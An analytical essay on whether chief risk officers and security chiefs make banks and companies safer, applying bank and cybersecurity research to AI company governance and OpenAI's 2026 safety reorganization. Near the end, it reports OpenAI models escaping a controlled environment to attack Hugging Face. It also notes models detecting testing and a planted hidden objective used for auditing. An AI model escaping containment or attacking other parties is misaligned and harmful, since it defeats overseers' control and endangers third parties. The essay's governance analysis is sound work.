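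But Bamberger and Mulligan had deliberately chosen leaders, and most of their evidence came from what those leaders said about their own work. Waldman tested their account in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) by talking to the engineers and designers who made the products. Many of them thought of privacy as encryption or a legal notice, and some had little contact with the privacy office. A privacy officer may therefore have influence among executives but little effect on the product. The companies that Bamberger and Mulligan admired most had tried to close this gap by placing privacy specialists in their business units.

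The offices that made a difference in these studies were responsible for a result, and outsiders could often see whether they had achieved it. For example, employers had to report how many of their managers were black women, and companies that lost customers' data had to tell those customers. The weaker offices were responsible for activities, such as holding a course or completing an assessment, that they could do perfectly without changing anything else. Contact with the people doing the work also mattered, as Waldman's study of engineers showed.

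Larkfield could apply this by making its risk executive responsible for the rate at which attacks succeed after release, and by letting an outside tester remeasure it. But its most serious risks may not produce countable results. An employer can count its managers every year, but Larkfield could go ten years without an attack on a hospital either because its safeguards worked or because nobody competent had tried.

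## Whether appointing a chief risk officer made banks safer

Outsiders can measure how banks perform, because bank shares trade every day and banks report their bad loans every quarter. Many banks also lost a great deal of money at the same time in 2007 and 2008. Researchers have used these records to test whether chief risk officers (CROs) restrain the banks that employ them. Their findings appear to conflict. Banks with strong risk offices did better in the financial crisis, but banks that appointed CROs went on to hold more of the newer and riskier derivatives. When Congress forced some banks to create the post, researchers found no reduction in risk.

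### An index of a risk office's strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, wanted to measure how much standing a bank's risk office had, as well as whether it existed. They built a Risk Management Index for 1994 to 2009 from the filings of 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

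The measure combines six facts about each bank in each year. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one or someone with equivalent duties, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors has worked in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee that year.

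Ellul and Yerramilli combined these facts using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among banks. The method gives more weight to features that tend to occur together, so they didn't have to decide how much committee meetings should count relative to a place among the top five earners. But the weights don't measure how much each feature reduces risk.

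The index's pay component divides the CRO's pay, excluding stock, by the chief executive's total pay. It leaves out the CRO's stock because someone paid largely in shares may have less reason to restrain risk-taking. Suppose a bank's chief executive earns $10 million in total, and its CRO receives $3 million in salary and bonus plus $1 million in stock. The bank's pay ratio is 3 divided by 10, or 0.30, slightly above the 2006 average of 0.27.

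Banks have to publish pay only for their five highest-paid executives. If Marlow's CRO were not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli would use the fifth-highest earner's pay instead and subtract one percentage point from the resulting ratio. If that person earned $2.2 million, Marlow would score 0.21, even if its CRO earned $800,000 and the true ratio was 0.08. A bank with no CRO also gets a pay score, usually based on its chief financial officer's pay. These substitutions make weak risk offices look stronger than they are, which should make it harder to find a link between the strength of a bank's risk office and the bank's risk. The results did become stronger when Ellul and Yerramilli gave banks without a CRO a score of zero.

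The index captures differences between banks that a count of CROs would miss. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a CRO or an equivalent officer, and by 2008 all of them did. But that year the officer was among the top five earners at only 34% of the banks, and 45% of the banks had no independent director with a background in finance on the risk committee.

### Strong risk offices in the financial crisis

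The main outcome was tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by averaging the losses on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year, about 13 days. The typical bank's shares fell 4.7% on such a day.

They then compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, allowing for differences in size, profitability, capital and other features. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 11% less tail risk, as well as fewer bad loans, higher profits and better shareholder returns. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with 5% less tail risk when they compared different banks, and 13% less when they compared each bank with itself at other times. For a typical bank, that would modestly reduce the loss on one of its worst days, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

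The scores of individual banks fit the pattern only loosely. JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 before the crisis and Wells Fargo 1.27, while Citigroup, which needed a large government rescue, scored 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia scored 0.83, well above the middle of the sample, and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. TCF Financial stayed profitable despite having the third-lowest score.

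The biggest difficulty is that banks choose how strong to make their risk offices. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its CRO a high rank, so the CRO's rank could be a result of the bank's caution more than a cause of it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk offices in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after large losses.

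To get better evidence of cause and effect, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for a reason a bank's risk office might grow stronger that was unrelated to the bank's own appetite for risk. Many banks had strengthened their risk offices between 1998 and 2000. Ellul and Yerramilli used the average change at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's later score, then tested whether a higher predicted score went with lower risk. It did, though the result for tail risk was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual. The method also assumes that changes at similar banks affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk office. That assumption could fail if investors or regulators were also pressing banks of a certain size to become more careful in other ways.

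It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”*, separated the officer's relative pay from the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher relative pay for the officer had higher profits in the crisis, but pay had no statistically significant link with tail risk. Banks with more experienced and active committees had fewer bad loans and better share returns, with a weaker link to lower tail risk. When the study compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part on its own had a significant link with tail risk. Two alternative versions of the full index also lost their significance in that comparison, so the main finding depends somewhat on how the index combines its components.

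It also remained unclear what the stronger banks had done differently. In an earlier version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, the link with mortgage securities was no longer significant once they allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks, and they found no significant link with derivatives trading during the crisis. One possible explanation comes from research they cited by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found that mortgage lenders had lower default rates on their loans when their risk managers received a larger share of the total paid to top executives.

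### Chief risk officers and the new derivatives

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied what banks did after appointing a CRO, using data from 1995 to 2010. Their sample was the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), an article from Ncontracts, which sells compliance software. They measured holdings of new derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. They found that banks with CROs went on to use these contracts more, though many of the contracts had never been tested in a serious crisis.

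The face value of credit derivatives at US banks rose from about $55 billion in 1997 to about $16 trillion in 2008. (Face value greatly overstates what a bank could lose, because many contracts cancel one another out.) Over the same years, nearly every large bank appointed a CRO. These two trends would look connected even if neither caused the other, so the finding depends on comparing banks that had appointed a CRO with similar banks that had not yet done so. By the end of the period, few large banks without a CRO were left to compare.

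Pernell and her coauthors gave two explanations. One is that CROs brought their own agenda. In a talk summarized in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), Dobbin placed the change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Compliance experts usually expand their role by exaggerating how likely the government is to punish the company. Dobbin argued that CROs acted differently because they had been trained to maximize returns for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association announcement that CROs "rebranded themselves" as people who could raise profits by shrinking banks' safety margins.

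Suppose Marlow's board allows its traders to risk losing up to $500 million, and they are currently risking $300 million. A cautious officer would leave the other $200 million unused as protection against mistakes in the bank's estimates. An officer trained to maximize returns might see it as idle capacity that shareholders are paying for, and let the traders use it. The bank would still be within its limit, but it would have no room for error. Derivatives make it easy to use up that capacity, because the bank can adjust its exposure without making or selling loans.

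The other explanation was moral licensing, with traders relaxing once their bank had hired a risk expert.

A bank's derivatives holdings cannot confirm either explanation, because they do not show whether the CRO recommended the derivatives, tolerated them or lost an argument about them, or whether traders had become careless. The University of Toronto compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, which assumes that the CROs themselves were to blame. An earlier version of the research, Dobbin's *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), also pointed to the influence of chief executives, fund managers and other powerful groups.

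A bank might also appoint a CRO because it plans to trade more derivatives and will need someone to manage them. Ellul and Yerramilli's figures fit this possibility. Banks with above-median scores held derivatives for trading with a face value of 1.8 times their assets, compared with less than 0.3 times for the other banks. Much of this gap reflects size, since the largest banks do most of the trading. Yet the banks with high scores had slightly lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days. Holding more derivatives does not always mean taking more risk, because derivatives can also protect a bank against a loss.

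### What happened when the law required the post

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, came closer to an experiment. The act and its rules required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The larger banks had until January 2015 to comply, and the others had until that July. Many already complied. The law forced the rest to change, so their own caution is less likely to explain both the change and any later fall in risk.

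*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 that were above the $10 billion threshold throughout, 14 had no risk committee when Dodd-Frank passed. Of the 23 above the $50 billion threshold, only four had no CRO. The paper compared the change in risk at the banks that had to act with the change at banks that already complied. This difference-in-differences method should remove the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis or the other parts of Dodd-Frank.

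Risk fell in both groups after the law passed, and the new risk committees had no detectable effect on it. But the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with share prices about 23% more volatile than the comparison predicted, measured against the median bank.

This probably does not mean that the new CROs made their banks more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the years up to 2010 the typical daily movement in share prices was 3.0% at banks that already had a CRO and 2.6% at banks that did not, and that it then fell to 1.4% at both. The drop was 1.6 points in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so under this method the new CROs would appear to have raised volatility by 0.4 points, even though it fell in both groups. Something like this seems to have happened. Balasubramanyan and colleagues noted that risk rose more during the crisis at banks that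 already had a risk committee or CRO, so it had further to fall afterward. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the apparent effect of the CRO was no longer significant.

They also compared banks just above the $10 billion asset threshold, which had to create a risk committee, with banks just below it, which did not, on the theory that banks so close in size are otherwise similar. They found no significant effect of the requirement. They could not repeat the test for CROs because only three banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold and met the other conditions.

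The finished version of the research, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), again found no evidence that either the committee or the CRO affected risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the researchers extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the test, using five measures of risk that included derivatives and bad loans. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the tests, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. If neither the committee nor the CRO had any effect, chance would still produce a few significant results in each direction, so 3% is roughly what one would expect. The 14% is higher than chance would suggest, but the tests reuse the same banks and so are far from independent.

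Four banks are too few to establish that a compulsory CRO has no effect. A real reduction of 5 or 10% could easily go undetected in a group that small. The evidence on risk committees is better because it covers 14 banks and a second method produced the same result. Even so, a small benefit could have gone undetected there too.

### Why the results differ

The three groups of researchers were comparing different things. The table sets out what differed between the banks in each case.

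| Researchers | Difference between the banks | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank and pay of the CRO, and experience and activity of the risk committee | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger offices went with lower tail risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether the bank had appointed a CRO | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Appointments went with more new derivatives |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to add a committee or CRO | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | No reduction in risk |

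A bank can appoint a CRO without giving that person much standing. Ellul and Yerramilli's index distinguishes CROs who are among their bank's five highest earners from those well below that level, while Pernell's comparison puts both in the same category. If only officers with high standing restrain a bank, studies that record only whether a bank has a CRO will mostly miss the effect, because they average those officers with the ones who have little standing.

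The researchers disagreed about who counted as a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief compliance officers with responsibility for the whole bank, and so found that 100% of their banks had a CRO by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title, so some of the four banks they classed as having no CRO in 2010 may already have had a senior person doing much of the job. For such a bank, complying with the law could have meant little more than changing a title, and there is no reason to expect that to reduce losses.

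A bank's reason for creating the post also matters. A board that wants a CRO will probably look for a strong candidate and listen to them, while a board that acts to satisfy a regulator can appoint someone easy to ignore. The Dodd-Frank rules were meant to prevent this by requiring CROs to have relevant experience and access to the board's risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from public filings whether the new officers met those requirements. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, also raises the possibility that the banks with most to gain from a CRO had already hired one. In that case the law affected only the banks where the post was least useful, and its failure to reduce risk there would be weak evidence about CROs elsewhere.

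Setting up risk oversight voluntarily does not seem to be enough, however. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Chris Hines and Gary Peters, which concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect. This fits the legitimacy view. So does one explanation that Balasubramanyan and colleagues considered for their own result, which is that banks created the committee or post without giving it any power. They also found that mentions of the word "risk" in banks' filings rose from about 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, and that the new requirements did not account for the increase.

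The evidence that a strong risk office makes banks safer is therefore better than the evidence that merely having a CRO does, but it is more open to the objection that careful banks choose strong offices. A convincing test would need a law that raised the standing of CROs at some banks and not at others. The heightened standards for large banks might have allowed such a test, since they applied above a threshold and gave the risk executive specific rights, but none of these researchers tested them.

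### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent case of a bank that went without a CRO, which federal rules require for a bank of its size. Laura Izurieta stopped serving as CRO in April 2022, and the bank did not replace her until it hired Kim Olson around the end of the year. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Many commentators treated the gap of about eight months as an explanation for the collapse.

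In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to control basic risks, and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. Most of the problems it described had begun before Izurieta left. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. In 2022, as rates rose, it removed hedges that would have protected it.

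When the bank's model showed too much risk in April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds or the deposits. The directors did not receive adequate information about the risks and did not hold managers to account. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and not on any measure of risk.

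The vacancy may have made it harder to change course in 2022, when selling bonds or buying protection would still have helped, and a strong CRO might have refused to accept the new assumption about deposits. But the bank made its worst decisions in 2020 and 2021, when it bought most of the bonds and had a CRO throughout. This fits the Dodd-Frank results better than it fits the idea that having a CRO keeps a bank safe.

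The case also shows a weakness in measuring a risk office from public filings. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, probably because the bank had lost its CRO and its supervisors were complaining. Ellul and Yerramilli's method would almost certainly have counted so many meetings as a sign of strength. A researcher who saw only the number of meetings would have given the bank a higher score in its last full year before it failed.

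### Measuring an AI risk office

Researchers who tried to repeat this work on AI companies would have too little data. A bank's share price yields about 250 daily observations a year, but a frontier company may release only three major models in that time. Suppose twelve companies each release three a year, half of the companies have strong risk offices, and a release leads to a serious incident 2% of the time at companies with weak offices and 1% of the time at the others. Strong offices would then halve the risk, a far larger effect than Ellul and Yerramilli found, but researchers would still need about 2,300 releases in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. At 18 releases a year per group, that would take almost 130 years.

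Some of the index's components would also need replacing. Founders of technology companies often take most of their pay in shares, or take very little pay. Sam Altman's reported salary from OpenAI in 2023 was about $76,000, so nearly any risk executive there would have scored above 1 on the pay ratio without being more powerful than the chief executive. The risk executive's rank and the board committee's expertise would be easier to apply to AI companies. In the bank data, the committee measures were more clearly linked to lower losses in the crisis than the officer's pay was. An AI company that recruits a prominent risk executive but has no director able to understand a safety evaluation may therefore be neglecting board expertise, the more useful of the two.

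Larkfield's directors should not expect a strong risk office to show benefits quickly. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high risk-management scores earned better returns for shareholders in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years, which made up most of the period they studied. An AI company could likewise go through many successful launches without seeing a benefit from its risk office, and notice mainly the delays it causes.

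Pernell and her coauthors' explanation for the growth in derivatives suggests a different danger. Suppose Larkfield keeps its rule against releasing a model if more than 1% of attacks succeed, and 0.3% succeed against its next model. Customers complain that the safeguards block too many harmless requests. A risk executive who sees her job as helping the company make full use of its limit could agree to loosen the safeguards until the rate reached 0.9%. She wouldn't have broken any rule and might be popular with the product team, but three times as many attacks would succeed. If the testers had underestimated the true rate by even a fifth, the model would be over the limit. Banks could at least check their risk estimates against decades of defaults and market crashes, and those estimates still failed in 2008.

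Because incidents are so rare, researchers would learn more from studying decisions. A company could record each objection its risk staff raised, the change or delay they asked for, and what it did in response. If Larkfield's staff had raised 20 objections in two years and won changes in 15 cases, outsiders would know that the office had affected what the company released, even if nobody could yet say how many attacks it had prevented. None of the bank studies had records of CROs' objections, and they used pay, titles and share prices to estimate the CRO's influence.

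## Whether it matters to whom the officer reports

Larkfield's directors have to decide whom their risk executive should report to. She would learn about a model's faults earlier if she reported to the head of research, but she would be freer to object to them if she reported to a committee of the board.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkfield's models will have 100 serious faults over several years. Engineers could fix 90 of them without delaying a launch, but the other ten would need a delay. A risk team inside research finds 80% of each kind. All 72 that need no delay get fixed, but the team wins a delay for only two of the other eight because its boss wants to launch. A team that reports to the board finds only 60% of each kind. All 54 that need no delay get fixed, and the team wins a delay for five of the other six.

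The team inside research therefore removes 74 faults (72 easy and 2 hard), and the board's team removes 59 (54 easy and 5 hard). But if a hard fault does more than six times as much harm as an easy one, the board's team prevents more harm. So a director who expects most of the harm to come from a rare catastrophe that only a delay would prevent has reason to accept a less well-informed risk executive in exchange for independence.

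### Bank officers who reported to the board

Banks offer the most direct evidence. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how US banks organized risk management in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks, but small banks rarely disclosed to whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported, so the comparison of reporting lines covers only 85 larger ones. The CRO reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had some other arrangement or no CRO.

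Shares in the average bank among the 85 fell 26% in those eighteen months. After controlling for size, capital, earlier returns and several features of the board, Aebi and colleagues estimated that banks whose CRO reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than the other 72. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. By these estimates, $100 of shares in an otherwise average bank would have ended the period worth roughly $98 if the CRO reported to the board and $46 if the CRO reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

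Other signs of a strong risk office mattered less. A CRO's seat on the executive board was not significantly linked to share returns. Having a risk committee was linked to worse returns unless, in the main estimate, the committee met more than six times a year. Banks with such a committee averaged about four meetings a year.

The effect of the reporting line is very large, perhaps too large to believe, and the sample is only thirteen banks. If one of the six banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had collapsed completely, it alone would have lowered the group's average by about 12 points.

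As with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, better-run banks may also have chosen the better structure. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting line before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. But they acknowledged that they could not separate the reporting line's effect from that of a bank's general caution, because they had no valid statistical instrument, meaning an outside influence on the reporting line that did not otherwise affect returns. When they repeated the test allowing for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, a rough guide to its caution, the results hardly changed. However, performance in 1998 did not predict returns in 2007 and 2008 among these larger banks, so allowing for it could not remove much of the problem.

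The finding is also hard to reconcile with Mikes's interviews, in which about two-thirds of the influential CROs reported to the chief executive. One possible explanation is that a CRO can influence strategy without being able to restrain it. A chief executive may consult a CRO constantly and still overrule them on important decisions. Both samples are also small enough that chance could explain the conflict.

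Reporting to the board helps only if the board wants less risk than the chief executive. In the full sample, banks with more directors from banking and insurance did worse in the crisis, and in some estimates so did banks with more independent directors. Aebi and colleagues suggested that boards had pushed their banks to maximize shareholders' wealth by taking risks that later turned out badly. They still recommended that the chief executive and the CRO hold equal rank and ideally both report to the board, though they warned that such a bank might earn less in normal years. If Larkfield were about to sell shares to the public, its directors might be as eager for a March launch as its chief executive.

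### Security officers and the executives they report to

Companies have argued for decades about whom the CISO should report to. Many CISOs report to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems and has to keep them working, finish projects on time and stay within budget. A CISO in that position may have to ask her own boss to delay a project or pay to replace old equipment. But the CIO's staff make most of the security fixes, so a CISO outside the department may find it harder to get them done.

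Surveys disagree about how common each arrangement is. *The CISO Report* (2025), from the software company Splunk, found that 82% of CISOs reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023. Oxford Economics surveyed 500 security leaders and 100 directors for the report. IANS Research and the recruiter Artico Search, which survey CISOs every year, mostly in North America, have usually found that the majority report to a CIO or another technology executive. The surveys use different samples, and a CISO who briefs the chief executive every month while the CIO sets their pay might name either as their boss. The 35-point rise in two years is probably due at least partly to whom Splunk surveyed.

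Advocates of independence often cite a 2013 survey of more than 9,000 executives by the accounting firm PwC and the magazines CIO and CSO. Companies whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than companies whose CISO reported to the chief executive. These are simple comparisons of what respondents reported about their own companies. Companies whose CISO reports to the chief executive may also spend more on security.

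Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, is an awkward case for those advocates. In 2017 hackers stole the personal details of about 148 million people through a software flaw that already had a fix. Equifax's chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer rather than the CIO, an arrangement that arose from a falling-out between an earlier security chief and CIO. Security staff had told colleagues to install the fix within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on the system the hackers entered. In 2018 the majority staff of the House oversight committee concluded that the structure had left a gap in accountability between the people who set security policy and the people who ran the systems. Equifax's next CISO reported to the chief executive.

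Academic researchers have studied closely related questions but have not quite settled this one. Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013), in *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches*, found fewer breaches at companies that had an information technology executive in top management. Such an executive is more likely to be a CIO than a CISO. If the link is causal, a CISO may be better placed reporting to a powerful CIO than to a weak one, and the boss's rank may matter more than the boss's title.

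Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues (2018) examined the CISO's independence more directly, in *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes*. Security staff and internal auditors had a better relationship where the CISO reported outside the IT department. Companies with a good relationship between the two recorded more control weaknesses and more security incidents, including incidents that had already done serious harm. Steinbart and colleagues considered the higher counts a success because they believed these companies were detecting more of their problems.

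### Why a stronger office may report more breaches

Suppose one company suffers 100 intrusions in a year, and its weak security office notices 30 of them. Another suffers 60, and its strong office notices 45. If both disclose everything they notice, the second company has 40% fewer intrusions but discloses 50% more. A researcher with only the public record would conclude that the strong office made things worse.

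*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) ran into this problem. It found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach than companies without one, but the link came mainly from new committees and weakened as committees grew older. A new committee may uncover breaches that its company would have missed, and later help prevent them, or companies may form such committees when they already expect trouble. Target hired its first CISO in 2014, a few months after hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million payment cards, so a comparison that ignored this timing would have wrongly counted the breach as one at a company with a CISO.

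The reporting line could also affect whether companies disclose the problems they detect. In Splunk's survey, 21% of CISOs said someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. CISOs often leave within a few years and can face personal legal claims after a breach, so they have reasons both to give in to such pressure and to refuse. If officers who report to the CIO give in more often, their companies will appear safer than they are.

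A company can avoid much of this bias by testing its security office with a known number of attacks. If it hires testers to simulate 50 intrusions and the office catches 35, the detection rate is 70%, whether or not anyone discloses a real breach. Anthropic used a similar method when it planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Larkfield could plant faults in a test model and count how many its risk team found while it sat inside research, then repeat the test after moving the team. That would measure how much being close to the researchers helps the team find faults, though not whether the team would speak up about them.

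### New York's rule on reports to the board

New York gives security officers some independence without specifying who their boss should be. Since 2017, its Department of Financial Services has required most of the banks, insurers and other financial companies it regulates to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who may work for the company, an affiliate or an outside contractor. At least once a year, the CISO must report in writing to the company's senior governing body, usually the board, on the security program and the material risks the company faces.

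The department strengthened the rule in November 2023. The annual report must now include plans for correcting serious inadequacies, and the CISO must promptly tell the board or senior officers about significant incidents and major changes to the program. The board must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee it and must confirm that management has provided sufficient resources. Each year the CISO and the highest-ranking executive must both sign a statement to the department certifying that the company materially complied with the rule or admitting that it did not.

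A CISO in New York can therefore work for a CIO and still have a legal duty to tell the directors what is wrong. The CIO may try to soften the report but cannot lawfully prevent it. Because every CISO has to write a report, writing one does not reveal a dispute with the CIO. The rule does less to give the CISO authority. A draft of the 2023 changes would have required companies to give the CISO adequate authority to manage security risks, including the ability to direct resources, but the final text left this out and made the board responsible for checking resources instead. The rule also does not protect the CISO's pay or job from the CIO.

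Larkfield could adopt the same arrangement for AI. Its risk executive would stay in research, where she finds more faults. Before each major release, she would send the board a written assessment, which the head of research could comment on but not edit. In the example of the 100 faults, she might then find 80% of them and win more than two delays out of eight. But New York's annual timetable would be too slow for a company that releases several major models a year.

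### OpenAI's reorganization in 2026

OpenAI moved safety closer to research in several steps. In spring 2026, Sam Altman stopped directly overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centers, according to a report in The Information summarized in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took over security.

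The next change came in July, when Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese as Johannes Heidecke left. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, according to Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff, who saw Chen's memo to staff. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, would report to her. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

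Besides Chen's wish to involve safety staff earlier in launch decisions, the memo gave a practical reason for the change. OpenAI was training models much faster, and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which made safety work harder to coordinate. A company spokesperson added that good safety decisions require knowing what a model can do, and good research decisions require knowing the dangers, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report relaying a Business Insider article.

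This argument is serious, because the example of the 100 faults shows that speed could matter a lot. Suppose shorter release cycles mean that a team outside research hears about each model too late and finds only 30% of the faults instead of 60%. It gets 27 easy faults fixed and, if it still wins five arguments in six, gets releases delayed for an average of 2.5 hard ones. A hard fault would then have to do more than 90 times as much harm as an easy one, up from six times, for the independent team to prevent more harm than the team inside research. But faster releases also put more pressure on the team inside research. If that team wins only one delay instead of two, the threshold falls from 90 times to 30.

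Critics focused on the chain of command. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary in an online newsletter, argued that this chain, which runs from the safety teams to Glaese and then to Chen, mattered more than how many safety leaders had left. Glaese's background in alignment makes her better able than most executives to understand a warning. But she is also responsible for research, so when the two conflict, she has to weigh a safety objection against her own other work before it reaches Chen. Such objections might concern behavior like that of GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's most capable model for agentic coding, which the company had just launched when the change was made. OpenAI said the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones.

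### The dispute over the preparedness team

When Heidecke's departure became public, OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier that year to deal with severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had since disbanded the preparedness team and divided its work by subject among existing groups. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but OpenAI no longer had a single team assessing catastrophic risks as a whole.

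The timing attracted attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of about $1 trillion, and several senior executives had just left. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, one person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization.

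OpenAI denied the central claim of the Financial Times story. TNW had repeated the story without asking the company for comment, and on August 18 it added the denial to its article. In it, a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" and said the research leads for the separate subjects all reported to her. OpenAI had not previously said publicly who was in charge of this work. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

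Brockman had already defended the restructuring, saying that the company's technical progress called for stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is Chen's argument from July applied to catastrophic risks.

Both accounts describe senior specialists handling separate subjects, and they differ mainly over whether those specialists still make up a team. The word "disbanded" is misleading if Jain can see all of their results, assign staff among them and write one assessment of a model, but it is fair if each specialist mostly works for the head of another group and sends Jain occasional updates. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from a list of reporting lines. Even on OpenAI's account, the executive who brings the subjects together now also runs the rest of the company's safety work, and Dylan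 Scandinaro, who previously focused only on catastrophic risks, works on AI self-improvement.

If nobody looks at all the test results together, a company could miss a danger that comes from several small changes combined. Suppose a Larkfield model is slightly better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, at working for days without supervision and at noticing when someone is testing it. Three specialists might each report a tolerable increase in their own area. Someone who saw all three results might ask whether the model could break out of a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's models did. But that incident happened before the reported breakup, so having a separate preparedness team did not prevent it.

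### OpenAI's structure in December 2026

As of December 2026, published accounts still describe the subject leads as reporting to Jain, Jain to Glaese and Glaese to Chen. At least two executives with responsibility for research therefore stand between the head of safety and the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues found that banks performed worst where the CRO reported to the chief executive. If that carried over to AI companies, it would count against OpenAI's arrangement, because its head of safety is even further from the board. But thirteen banks are weak evidence about an AI company, and a bank's CRO can usually value a loan without a trader's help, whereas a head of AI safety may need researchers' help to assess a model. The Equifax breach also suggests that simply moving Jain's teams elsewhere could cause problems.

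It may be better to ask OpenAI whether the head of safety's own written assessment reaches the directors unedited, which is the question behind New York's rule. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that could receive it. If the directors do get it unedited, there is less reason to worry that Jain's reporting to Glaese keeps information from them, though Glaese and Chen would presumably still have a large say in her pay and her future at the company.

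OpenAI has since added some independent evaluation from outside this chain. On November 16 it announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

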